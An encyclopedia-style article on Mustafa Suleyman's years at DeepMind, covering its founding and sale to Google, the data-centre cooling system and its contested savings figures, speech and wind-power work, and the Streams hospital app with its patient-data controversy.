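# Mustafa Suleyman as DeepMind's co-founder and head of applied AI

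## Founding DeepMind and selling it to Google, 2010–2014

Mustafa Suleyman (born 1984) is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in January 2014. Suleyman then ran DeepMind's Applied AI division, which turned the company's research into working systems for Google and British hospitals. He left in 2019 for a policy job at Google, and since 2024 he has been chief executive of Microsoft AI. While at DeepMind, he also tried to place its technology under outside oversight, starting with the terms of the sale to Google.

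### The founders

The fullest account of the early company is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. It is mainly about Hassabis, who gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' description of the book, Mallaby also drew on detractors, including Suleyman, Hassabis's "estranged cofounder".

Hassabis brought a background in games and neuroscience. At thirteen he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and as a teenager he programmed the hit video game *Theme Park*. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843*, he went on to study computer science at Cambridge and then ran a games studio, Elixir. He closed it in 2005, after its ambitious political simulation was released in reduced form to lukewarm reviews. Hassabis then took a doctorate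 at University College London (UCL) on memory and imagination. By this time he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, and he thought he had to understand the brain first.

Legg, a New Zealander, contributed expertise in the theory of machine intelligence. He had helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, when most researchers thought talk of it was cranky. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, examined mathematical models of an ideally intelligent agent. He and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg met Hassabis at UCL in 2009.

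Suleyman's background was outside science. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Suleyman's father was a Syrian cab driver who could not read, and that his parents separated when he was about fifteen and both then went abroad, leaving him and a younger brother to fend for themselves. He studied philosophy and theology at Oxford, but hated it and dropped out at nineteen. He helped build the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London. After that he helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that applied conflict-resolution methods to social problems for clients including the United Nations and the Dutch government.

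Mohammed Mamdani founded the helpline in August 2001, when Suleyman was turning seventeen. But according to biographical notes such as O'Reilly's *Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman left Oxford at nineteen to help set it up, and Mallaby places its creation after the Iraq War. Presumably Suleyman joined as a schoolboy and later left university to work on it.

Suleyman got to know Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother, who was Suleyman's best friend. Hodson reports that Hassabis, while still at school, told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to model its dynamics and solve its toughest social problems. But Hassabis finished school in 1992, when Suleyman was about eight, so the conversation must have happened later, if it happened in this form at all. According to Mallaby, Hassabis eventually recruited Suleyman to DeepMind with a pitch at a poker game.

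Suleyman became chief product officer and held that title until the sale. His work in that role is hard to establish, partly because DeepMind had so few products. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that when investors asked to see one, Hassabis would reply that he was working on the biggest invention in human history. Mobile Marketing Magazine, in *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014), reported that the first commercial applications had been in simulations, e-commerce and games. Such work would normally fall to a chief product officer, but Suleyman's involvement is only an inference from his title. Some of the press left him out, including Cult of Mac, which in 2014 named the founders as Hassabis, Legg and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who was in fact an investor. Another news story about the sale, *Google buys artificial intelligence startup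 DeepMind for $500 million*, correctly named Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman.

A *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, published on the Substack millicosm, contrasts the founders' temperaments. It says Legg talked about radical life extension and Hassabis dreamed of solving protein folding, while Suleyman would talk to nurses and learn that they needed better pagers. This fairly describes his later hospital work but is weak evidence of what he did before 2014.

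### "Solve intelligence"

Hodson dates DeepMind's official founding to 15 November 2010 and says its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The reasoning was that a system with a general ability to learn would not need to be rebuilt for each new problem. Hassabis told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems.

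The second half of the slogan varies with the speaker. The "everything else" version is still associated with Hassabis. When Jonathan Levin interviewed him for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Levin described the founding vision in those words, and Hassabis did not correct him. WARC's *Intelligence is an engineering problem*, a report of a talk by Suleyman, describes the team as working to "solve intelligence and make the world a better place". DeepMind's website in early 2014 used the drier phrase "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", as quoted by Mobile Marketing Magazine.

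There is little evidence that the two endings, one about scope and the other about benefit, reflect the two founders' characters. The WARC report dates from after the sale, when Suleyman's job was to find uses for the technology, and none of these wordings comes from a 2010 document. The best evidence for the early version is Hodson's statement that the mission had not changed since the founding.

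### Why they bet on learning

Hassabis set out the technical case in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. In Hodson's account, he proposed to pursue AGI by borrowing the brain's general methods, above all its ability to learn from experience and to replay that experience during sleep. He rejected the two usual routes. One was to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, which researchers had tried in the 1980s and 1990s with disappointing results. The other was to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he thought was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

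In practice this meant combining neural networks with reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program that learns to predict or decide by adjusting many numerical weights to fit data. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes. Games suited this combination well because they provide a contained world and a score, and a computer can play them repeatedly at high speed.

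The Atari program of 2013 showed what the founders had in mind. It received the screen's pixels and the score but had no programmed knowledge of how to play. A neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow from each possible move. The program mostly chose the move with the highest estimate and sometimes tried one at random. It then compared that estimate with the points it had just won plus its new estimate of future points, and adjusted the network's weights to narrow the gap. It also stored past moments of play and trained on them again.

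The same design learned several different games without changes to the code, and surpassed human players at *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Enduro*. DeepMind did not reach better than human play on all 57 games of the standard set until 2020, so the *Book Review* on millicosm is too generous in treating a demonstration in December 2013 as the completion of the whole Atari challenge. Still, one learning method had mastered several tasks that nobody had programmed it to do, which was a small-scale version of what the founders had bet on. The credit belongs to the research team, which included Hassabis's old colleague David Silver.

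### Safety and the early backers

Some of the people around DeepMind thought the kind of machine its founders wanted was an existential risk, meaning that it might end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Legg had the closest ties to them. His thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, a Californian group devoted to such risks, and in June 2011 he discussed the risks of AI in an interview on the forum LessWrong.

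DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, through the same circle. According to the millicosm *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known writer, introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about the balance between bishop and knight in chess, and pitched the company at Thiel's house the next day. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel invested about $2 million for half the company. Hodson puts Thiel's share at £1.4 million of the £2 million raised, which is roughly the same sum.

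Thiel's backing is weak evidence of concern about safety, however. He was the Singularity Institute's biggest donor, but he had told the previous year's summit that his main fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

Tallinn had different motives, which he described in a talk that the Future of Life Institute published. A four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky in 2009 persuaded him that advanced AI would probably turn out badly by default. In early 2011 he approached Hassabis after seeing him present his research at a conference, and their conversation led to Tallinn investing in DeepMind and joining its board. He said he invested in AI companies so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen.

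Tallinn also recalled a lunch at which Hassabis showed him a video of the Atari program playing *Breakout*. The program had learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks. As a technologist, Tallinn marvelled, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a sudden, unexpected ability. He and Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm Founders Fund raised concerns that Tallinn believed resonated with the DeepMind team.

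The evidence about Suleyman himself comes mostly from his later testimony. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interest in AI risk, that in 2011 he went to the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, which he thought might have been the first proper gathering on AGI safety. He recalled that at the end of the day people passed round a sheet of paper and wrote when they expected AGI to arrive, and that their answers varied hugely. His account places him among those worried about AGI within months of DeepMind's founding, but he gave it in 2023, while promoting a book about the dangers of AI.

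Reviews of Mallaby's book give different impressions of Suleyman. The millicosm reviewer concludes that he never believed in world-changing superintelligence, while *Book review* on LessWrong finds him consistently focused on medium to large risks from AI. Both could be right, since a person can doubt that a machine will soon remake the world and still worry about who controls it. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity, so the terms DeepMind's founders demanded from a buyer are stronger evidence than their talk of safety.

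### The sale to Google

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. In Mallaby's account, as summarised in the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel had declined to invest further by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, which he hated. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games. Press reports from the time of the sale said DeepMind had raised over $50 million and had between 50 and 75 staff, so it was probably not close to bankruptcy. But AI researchers' salaries were rising fast and the research needed more and more computing power, and Google could pay for both.

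At least two others besides Google wanted to buy DeepMind. Elon Musk, already a small shareholder, tried to buy the company, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computers it needed. Facebook was the more serious rival. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, mainly to put pressure on Google, and tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about these as he had been about AI, so Hassabis decided that he did not grasp what mattered.

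Facebook offered more money than Google, according to the LessWrong review. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from USI, Legg's old university in Switzerland, seems to conflict with this. It cites analysts who told the *Financial Times* that Google offered better terms, but "terms" may not mean price, and the founders were bargaining for more than money. The dinner story also comes from Hassabis and flatters him.

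Google confirmed the purchase but would not comment on the price, so the published figures vary. The news site Re/code reported $400 million, and its competitor The Information reported more than $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million. The Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a biographical note from his DeepMind years, gives $650 million, and Mallaby gives £400 million, or $658 million. The last two are nearly the same, and Mallaby's is probably the best available because he had access to the sellers. Re/code's figure may be the sterling price mislabelled as dollars, but that is a guess.

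The founders' main condition was an ethics and safety board. Reporters knew of it within days of the sale, but the details came five years later from Hodson. A person familiar with the transaction told him that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be developed, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. His account of the contract rests on anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions. Press accounts of the sale also describe a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

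Two reviews of Mallaby's book give different impressions of who pushed hardest for the board. The millicosm reviewer writes as if the idea were Hassabis's, while the LessWrong reviewer calls Suleyman the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for it. Suleyman was one of Mallaby's sources, so some of that credit may come from Suleyman himself. But the LessWrong account is consistent with how he spent much of the following decade, after the board had failed to become the check its founders wanted.

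As Hodson describes it, the agreement governed a technology that nobody had yet built. It seems to have had little bearing on the ordinary products that DeepMind might now make for Google, which became Suleyman's job. He went from chief product officer to head of Applied AI, responsible, according to the Berggruen Institute, for integrating DeepMind's technology "across a wide range of Google products". His role soon expanded to include work on data centres and hospital wards.

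## Cooling Google's data centres and other work for Google, 2014–2019

In July 2016 DeepMind and Google announced that machine learning had cut the energy needed to cool a Google data centre by 40%. This is probably the best-known practical result of Suleyman's years as head of Applied AI. By 2018 a new version of the system was controlling the cooling equipment directly. The engineers explained fairly fully how both versions worked but published much less about the savings, which press reports often exaggerated.

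### Why cooling is hard to run well

Servers turn the electricity they consume into heat. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) explains that in a typical data centre, fans blow the hot air across coils of cold water. The warmed water goes to cooling towers, where evaporation cools it, and to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Operators choose how many pumps, towers and chillers to run, how hard to run them and what temperatures to aim for.

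These choices interact. A fan's power consumption rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed can move about as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the power. Running more cooling towers therefore tends to save energy. Running more chillers doesn't always do so, because chillers become inefficient when lightly loaded. At one plant, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found that two chillers used more power than one when demand for cooling was low, but less when it was high. Making the water from the towers colder takes more fan power but reduces the power the chillers need. The best combination changes with the weather and the servers' workload.

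In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) argued for machine learning because engineers' formulas and intuition often miss how conditions in a data centre interact, and nobody can write a rule for every combination of conditions. Each data centre also has its own design, so settings that suit one may not suit another.

### Google's first model

Google's engineers had started on the problem before DeepMind joined them. Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, traced the work to Jim Gao, an engineer on the data centre team who had studied machine learning on his own initiative. Gao began it as a "20 percent project", under Google's custom of letting employees spend part of their time on something outside their job.

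Gao built a neural network to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean all the energy went to computing. Google's average had fallen from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, mostly through better engineering practice, and further gains were getting harder to find. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao described a network with 19 inputs, such as server load, outdoor humidity and the number of chillers running. He trained and tested it on about two years of readings taken every five minutes.

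The model's predictions were wrong by 0.004 on average, which Kava presented as 99.6% accuracy. That figure overstates how well the model did, because the PUE of an efficient site stays close to 1.1. The error is about 4% of the 0.1 that represents overhead. Gao also shuffled the readings before setting some aside for testing, so the network had probably trained on readings taken within minutes of many of the test readings. A trial on real equipment was more convincing. The model predicted that supplying the server floor with water 3°F warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005, and three weeks of operation confirmed this for periods when the cooling towers were working without the chillers.

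### The 2016 system

DeepMind's researchers joined the data centre team only a few months before the July 2016 announcement, according to Evans and Gao. Gao seems to have brought this about, as Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* credits him with persuading his bosses to let him work with the team behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

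To build the new system, the engineers used data that thousands of sensors had already recorded, including temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints (the target values that operators give the equipment). They trained several neural networks on this data, each to predict the average future PUE. Software could then look for the settings with the lowest predicted PUE.

Aiming only to save energy would have been dangerous, because the simplest way to do that is to cool less. The engineers therefore trained two more ensembles to predict the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour. The software used these to simulate each recommended action and check that it would keep the building within its operating limits. Operators then vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

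Suleyman gave more detail in a conference talk, which The Energyst's *DeepMind AI* reported. He said the team condensed about 1,200 variables describing the state of the plant to about 120, and that actions included changing the number of active chillers. He concluded from the results that it helped to spread the load thinly over more equipment and to move load quickly between parts of the plant, and that sending less water through the chiller could save energy across the whole system.

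He said the first of these lessons was very surprising to the people who had been running the system. But Gao had predicted in his earlier paper that running more cooling towers would lower PUE, and explained why, so at least one member of the data centre team had known part of this lesson for two years.

### What the percentages measured

Evans and Gao reported a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling, which they equated to a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead". The second percentage is smaller because overhead, the part of PUE above 1, also includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies that a cooling system cannot remove.

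A hypothetical data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing and a PUE of 1.12, Google's average at the time, would draw 112 MW, of which 12 MW is overhead. Cutting the overhead by the published 15% would save 1.8 MW, or 1.6% of the total, and lower the PUE to about 1.10. The published 40% cut in cooling energy would account for the same 1.8 MW, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead, or 4.5 MW in this example.

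Many accounts turned this into a much larger saving. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* reported a 15% cut in data centre energy. Theo Priestley, writing for the technology site Digit in 2018, attributed to Suleyman a projected 15% cut in the annual energy use of "the entire data centre fleet". At a PUE of 1.12, all the overhead together is less than 11% of the building's energy, so even cooling that used no electricity could not save 15%. If Priestley quoted Suleyman correctly, Suleyman had confused the overhead with the building's total energy use.

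A 1.6% saving is still valuable at the scale of Google's data centres, particularly if it requires little new equipment. But it is a modest improvement to buildings that Google's engineers had already made efficient.

### Direct control in 2018

Operators who used the recommendation system told its developers that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The system developed in response was already operating in several Google data centres, according to Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*.

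Every five minutes the software took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy consumption, and the software picked the combination that would use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. It then sent the instructions from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system carried them out.

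Since no person now approved each action, the engineers built in eight safety mechanisms. One measured uncertainty, and the software discarded any of the billions of possible actions that it had low confidence in. The software also checked its chosen actions against a list of constraints the operators had written, and the local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules.

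Gasparik and colleagues reported average savings of around 30%. Savings were 12% when autonomous control began and grew over nine months, which they attributed to the system learning from more data. They also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability. In the illustrative data centre above, a 30% cut in cooling energy would save about 1.35 MW, or 1.2% of the total.

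The 2016 and 2018 figures were measured differently, so the ten-percentage-point gap between them doesn't show that direct control worked worse than advice. The 2016 figure comes from switching the recommendations on and off, while the 2018 figure compares electricity per unit of cooling with a historical baseline. A historical baseline also makes it hard to separate the effect of learning from changes in weather or equipment. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, was impressed that the system had learned to exploit winter conditions by producing colder water than usual, a saving that would presumably shrink in summer.

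### How strong is the evidence?

The public evidence for the 40% is one graph, covering what Evans and Gao called a typical day of testing at a live data centre. PUE fell sharply when the recommendations were turned on and rose again as soon as they were turned off. Weather and workload rarely change so abruptly at just the right moments, so the graph is good evidence that the system had an effect. But because the engineers chose the day and did not name the site, it is poor evidence for the average size of that effect. Evans and Gao also describe the savings inconsistently, both as "up to" 40% and as 40% achieved consistently.

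If every site had cut its overhead by 15%, Google's fleet-wide average PUE would have dropped from 1.12 to about 1.10. In August 2018 the trade publication Electronics Cooling found it was still around 1.12. ITPro had reported a plan to use the technology in all of Google's data centres from 2017, but the 2018 announcement mentioned only "multiple" sites. Perhaps the roll-out was slower than planned, or the typical saving was smaller than on the day in the graph.

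Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in a publication so that other operators could benefit, but it seems never to have appeared. In 2022, DeepMind's own researchers cited the 2018 announcement as their reference for Google's cooling system. Lazic and colleagues cited the work behind the 40% claim as a success, then worked on a different part of the problem, the fans and water valves on the server floor. Their simple linear model, trained on three hours of experimentation, had the potential to save about 9% of server-floor cooling costs. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) wrongly credits them with criticising the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility, though the criticism itself is reasonable.

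The paper by Luo and colleagues gives the fullest technical account of DeepMind's approach, though it covers buildings that were not Google's. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, at a university campus and at a complex containing shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The program received 50 measurements and set 12 controls. Every five minutes it evaluated about 100,000 possible actions, all within fixed limits on the equipment. An ensemble of neural networks predicted the energy use resulting from each action and 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds.

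The program measured uncertainty by the spread of the ensemble's predictions. It kept an action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction for a constrained quantity, σ is the spread, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Among the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried a more uncertain action to learn from the result. The engineers retrained the networks every day on the latest results.

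Exploration mattered because the ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so it had made many of the same choices throughout the historical records. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other readings alone, without using the actions. Such a network can score well on past data and still be useless for choosing actions.

The researchers tested the program for about three months at each site. It alternated days with Trane's ordinary controller, so both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The program achieved savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other while maintaining comfort. The ordinary controller had been tuned in preparation for the trial, so the gain over an average plant might be larger.

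This is a much better test than the 2016 graph, and the savings were much smaller. The earlier figures could still be right, because demand for cooling changes more often in a shopping complex than in a Google data centre, and these plants had several chillers to coordinate. But 9–13% is the best-supported estimate of what DeepMind's method could save, and 40% is best treated as the result of an early trial at one site.

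### Was it reinforcement learning?

Suleyman linked the cooling work to the Atari program, telling his audience that in both cases the system learned to connect the state of its surroundings with rewarding behaviour. Not everyone accepts the connection. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the experiments with Trane as reinforcement learning but declines to count Google's data centres without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. (Elsewhere he does refer to the Google work as "earlier reinforcement learning".)

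However, Luo and colleagues wrote that their core reinforcement learning algorithm was "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". They worked for DeepMind and Google, so they were in a position to know, but this sentence does not describe the data centre algorithm in technical detail.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. A program that predicts the results of its options and picks the best can fit either label. The Trane system was clearly reinforcement learning because it acted, learned from the results and sometimes experimented. The 2016 system, as its makers described it, learned from past records and left people to take the actions, so it was closer to prediction followed by a search. The 2018 system acted on its own and reportedly improved with experience. Given that and Luo and colleagues' testimony, it was probably reinforcement learning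 too.

### Cooling systems since then

Commercial use has grown faster than the published evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) examined 28 studies of energy control and found that 18 relied on simulation alone and only five involved physical hardware or a working facility. They classified the studies from abstracts, so the counts are approximate. In one of the exceptions, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre with a controller trained on recorded data.

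Gao now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI for data centres and similar plants. Its chief technology officer is Vedavyas Panneershelvam, an AlphaGo engineer who worked with Gao on Google's cooling. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Phaidra has raised $120 million and is collaborating with the chipmaker Nvidia. In October 2026 the data centre operator Aligned began deploying Phaidra's Prism software across its sites (Salivio, 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*). Prism looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions, but it has read-only access to the equipment, and in that respect is more like the advisory system of 2016 than the autonomous one of 2018.

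### Who did the work, and Suleyman's part

Most of the documented engineering credit belongs to Gao, who built the first model and co-wrote both announcements. The version of the 2016 announcement on Google's blog, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, lists him as a Google data centre engineer and Richard Evans as a research engineer at DeepMind. In 2018 his co-authors were Amanda Gasparik of Google and Chris Gamble of DeepMind, and by then Gao had moved to DeepMind. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* also names Panneershelvam, though the company has an interest in crediting its founders.

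Later writers have tended to give DeepMind too much credit. ITPro wrote that DeepMind had been working on the algorithms for two years by 2016, but that was how long Google's own effort had been running. Even Lazic and colleagues, who worked at Google, credited DeepMind with the results in Gao's 2014 white paper.

Suleyman signed neither announcement, and there is no record that he designed the system. He was responsible for bringing DeepMind's technology into Google, including this work, and he was the project's public advocate. He told reporters that the algorithm could learn from far more conditions than any operator would experience. At the conference he recalled that Google's engineers "were very cynical about whether we could do that", and he presented the project as a step towards using AI against climate change.

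He also planned to offer the system commercially, as a service to other data centres and energy-intensive industries. The trials with Trane came closest to this, but they took place after he left DeepMind. It is unclear how much he did inside the company to secure staff for the project or access to Google's buildings. This would be normal work for the head of such a division, and there is rarely a public record of it.

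### Speech, phones and wind power

Applied AI also worked on features for Google that reached far more people than the cooling system did, and in 2017 Google offered to take the division over. The most important of these features began as a research project, WaveNet, which DeepMind presented in September 2016. WaveNet is a neural network that produces speech one audio sample at a time. Each second of speech contains at least 16,000 samples, and WaveNet predicts each one from those before it. In DeepMind's listening tests, it closed more than half the gap in quality between the best existing computer voices and human speech, in both American English and Mandarin.

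The first version of WaveNet was far too slow for a product. A year later DeepMind announced a version 1,000 times faster, which could generate a second of speech in 50 milliseconds, and Google used it for the Google Assistant's voices in American English and Japanese. Aäron van den Oord and his fellow researchers designed the original, and Applied AI's task was to help make it usable.

In May 2018 DeepMind announced that it had worked with Google's Android team on Adaptive Battery, a feature that predicts which apps a phone's owner will need soon and restricts the others. Google said at its developer conference that month that apps woke the processor about 30% less often with the feature. That should extend battery life, though not necessarily by 30%.

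DeepMind also worked on wind power, which is worth more to an electricity grid if the supplier can promise in advance how much it will deliver. In a February 2019 post, *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy*, DeepMind described a neural network that used weather forecasts and past turbine data to predict the output of wind farms 36 hours ahead. The farms, in the central United States, had 700 MW of capacity and supplied Google. The system used these predictions to recommend hourly delivery commitments a full day in advance. DeepMind reported that this had raised the value of the wind energy by roughly 20%, compared with making no such commitments. The turbines produced no extra electricity, and a comparison with commitments based on ordinary forecasts would have been a harder test.

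## DeepMind Health and the hospitals, 2015–2019

In February 2016 Suleyman, whose mother had been a nurse in the National Health Service (NHS), launched DeepMind Health, a programme to build technology for hospitals. Many clinicians liked its first product, a phone app, but the app also led to a long dispute about how DeepMind had obtained the medical records of about 1.6 million people.

### Why hospitals

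At the launch, Suleyman said he wanted the NHS to thrive and its clinicians to have the tools and support they needed. He argued that patients were coming to harm because warning signs did not reach the right doctor or nurse in time, in hospitals that still relied on pagers and paper. He presented two apps, neither of which used machine learning. DeepMind had built Streams with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals. Hark, which managed clinicians' tasks, came from a team at Imperial College London whose company DeepMind had bought.

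The hospital chose kidney injury as the first target. According to the High Court judgment in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), Cían Hughes, a doctor, had been working at University College London (UCL) on a system to detect the condition sooner. When that project ended in 2015, the Royal Free and UCL approached DeepMind to build a replacement.

Suleyman also had a financial motive. Nobody had yet measured any savings at the hospitals, but Mallaby reports that Suleyman expected them to pay a share of what they saved, which would help fund a DeepMind independent of Google.

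### How Streams worked

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, often caused by infection, dehydration or drugs. It affects up to 15% of adults admitted to British hospitals. The usual sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

In 2014 the NHS told English hospitals to look for acute kidney injury with a standard formula. The formula divides a patient's latest creatinine result by a baseline, which is either the lowest result of the past week or the median of the past year. A ratio of 1.5 or more generally triggers an alert, and ratios of 2 and 3 mark the more severe stages. A smaller rise can also trigger an alert if it happens within 48 hours. Streams used this formula, and Hughes told the court that it involved no artificial intelligence.

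Streams got test results to specialists faster. Doctors at the Royal Free had typically read blood tests in batches at the end of the day, on a desktop computer, and laboratory staff telephoned the ward about worrying ones. Streams checked each result as it arrived and sent alerts to the kidney doctors' iPhones. Nurses who specialised in deteriorating patients received the more serious alerts. The screen showed the stage of the kidney injury, a graph of past creatinine results, earlier diagnoses and any life-threatening complication, such as high potassium. The team could then decide whom to see first and record what they had done.

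In October 2015, DeepMind applied for ethical approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury and general deterioration, arguing that the NHS formula missed some cases and raised false alarms. A committee approved the study that November, but Google and DeepMind said in their court evidence that they never pursued it.

### What the evaluations found

Streams went live in February 2017. Researchers from UCL, the Royal Free and DeepMind evaluated it in three papers published in July 2019, all listing Suleyman as an author. They had set out their design two years earlier in *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway*, so they could not choose their main measure of success after seeing the results. That measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its baseline by discharge.

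The researchers compared the Royal Free Hospital before and after it adopted Streams, and used Barnet Hospital, which did not have the app, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. The data from after adoption covered only 18 weeks, from May to September 2017. The Royal Free introduced Streams together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, so the studies could not separate the app's effect from the effects of the other two.

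*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) found no sudden improvement in recovery among patients who already had kidney injury when they reached the emergency department. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no change, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.87, so the study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Recovery rates improved gradually at the Royal Free, but not by significantly more than at Barnet.

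Clinicians did recognise the condition more reliably. In a sample of patients' notes, the share of unrecognised cases fell from 12.4% (33 of 266) to 3.3% (8 of 242). The median time doctors took to stop or adjust drugs that can damage the kidneys fell from 207.5 minutes to 145. Treatment for infection did not become significantly faster. The researchers examined notes only from the Royal Free, so they could not compare these improvements with Barnet, as they did for the other results.

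The results were similar for patients who developed kidney injury later in their stay. In *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, Connell, Raine and colleagues (2019) found no effect on recovery (odds ratio 1.00) and no reliable effect on deaths. Cardiac arrests fell sharply across the Royal Free, but they also fell at Barnet.

The most favourable finding was that the average cost of an admission fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet, but this is weak support for a business based on sharing hospitals' savings. The confidence interval ran from £222 to £4,024, and the figure left out the cost of the technology. The source of the saving is also unclear. The researchers named length of stay as one of the main contributors, yet they also found that patients stayed longer at both hospitals after Streams arrived.

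Staff accounts were more positive than the statistical results. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (Connell, Black and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with 19 clinicians. One kidney doctor estimated that having results on a phone saved at least a couple of hours a day, and a nurse was sure the app had saved lives. Others complained of extra work and of "nonsense alerts" from the NHS formula, and some kidney doctors worried about who was responsible for a patient once an alert had gone out.

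One explanation the researchers offered for the lack of effect on recovery is that creatinine rises hours or even days after the kidneys are injured, so even a faster alert may come too late. The Royal Free's results were also already better than the national average, which left less room for improvement.

### The patient records

The Royal Free signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK, DeepMind's sister company, on 29 September 2015. The agreement described a project called Patient Rescue that was much broader than Streams. Besides kidney alerts, it covered "diagnosis and decision support" for a range of conditions and organs.

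The following month the trust took a live data feed that had been going to UCL and redirected it to DeepMind. It also sent DeepMind a large batch of older records. The feed carried messages about admissions, discharges, test orders and results, with names, addresses, dates of birth and sometimes clinicians' free-text notes. A separate set of codes described past diagnoses and procedures. DeepMind kept the data encrypted on its own servers in a third party's data centre, and few of its staff had access. Nobody asked the patients for permission or told them that their data was being shared.

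The public announcement in February 2016 did not mention the scale of this. Hodson, then a reporter at *New Scientist*, revealed it after obtaining the agreement that spring. According to *Private by default*, a 2025 law article, he reported that the records would include people's HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions.

Hodson and the legal scholar Julia Powles then wrote the main academic critique, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). They objected to the project's lack of openness and to the transfer of a whole population's data to a large private company. They pointed out that, by the Royal Free's own figures, kidney injury affected about one patient in six, so most of the records belonged to people who would never need the alerts. DeepMind and the Royal Free replied that the paper contained serious factual and analytical errors.

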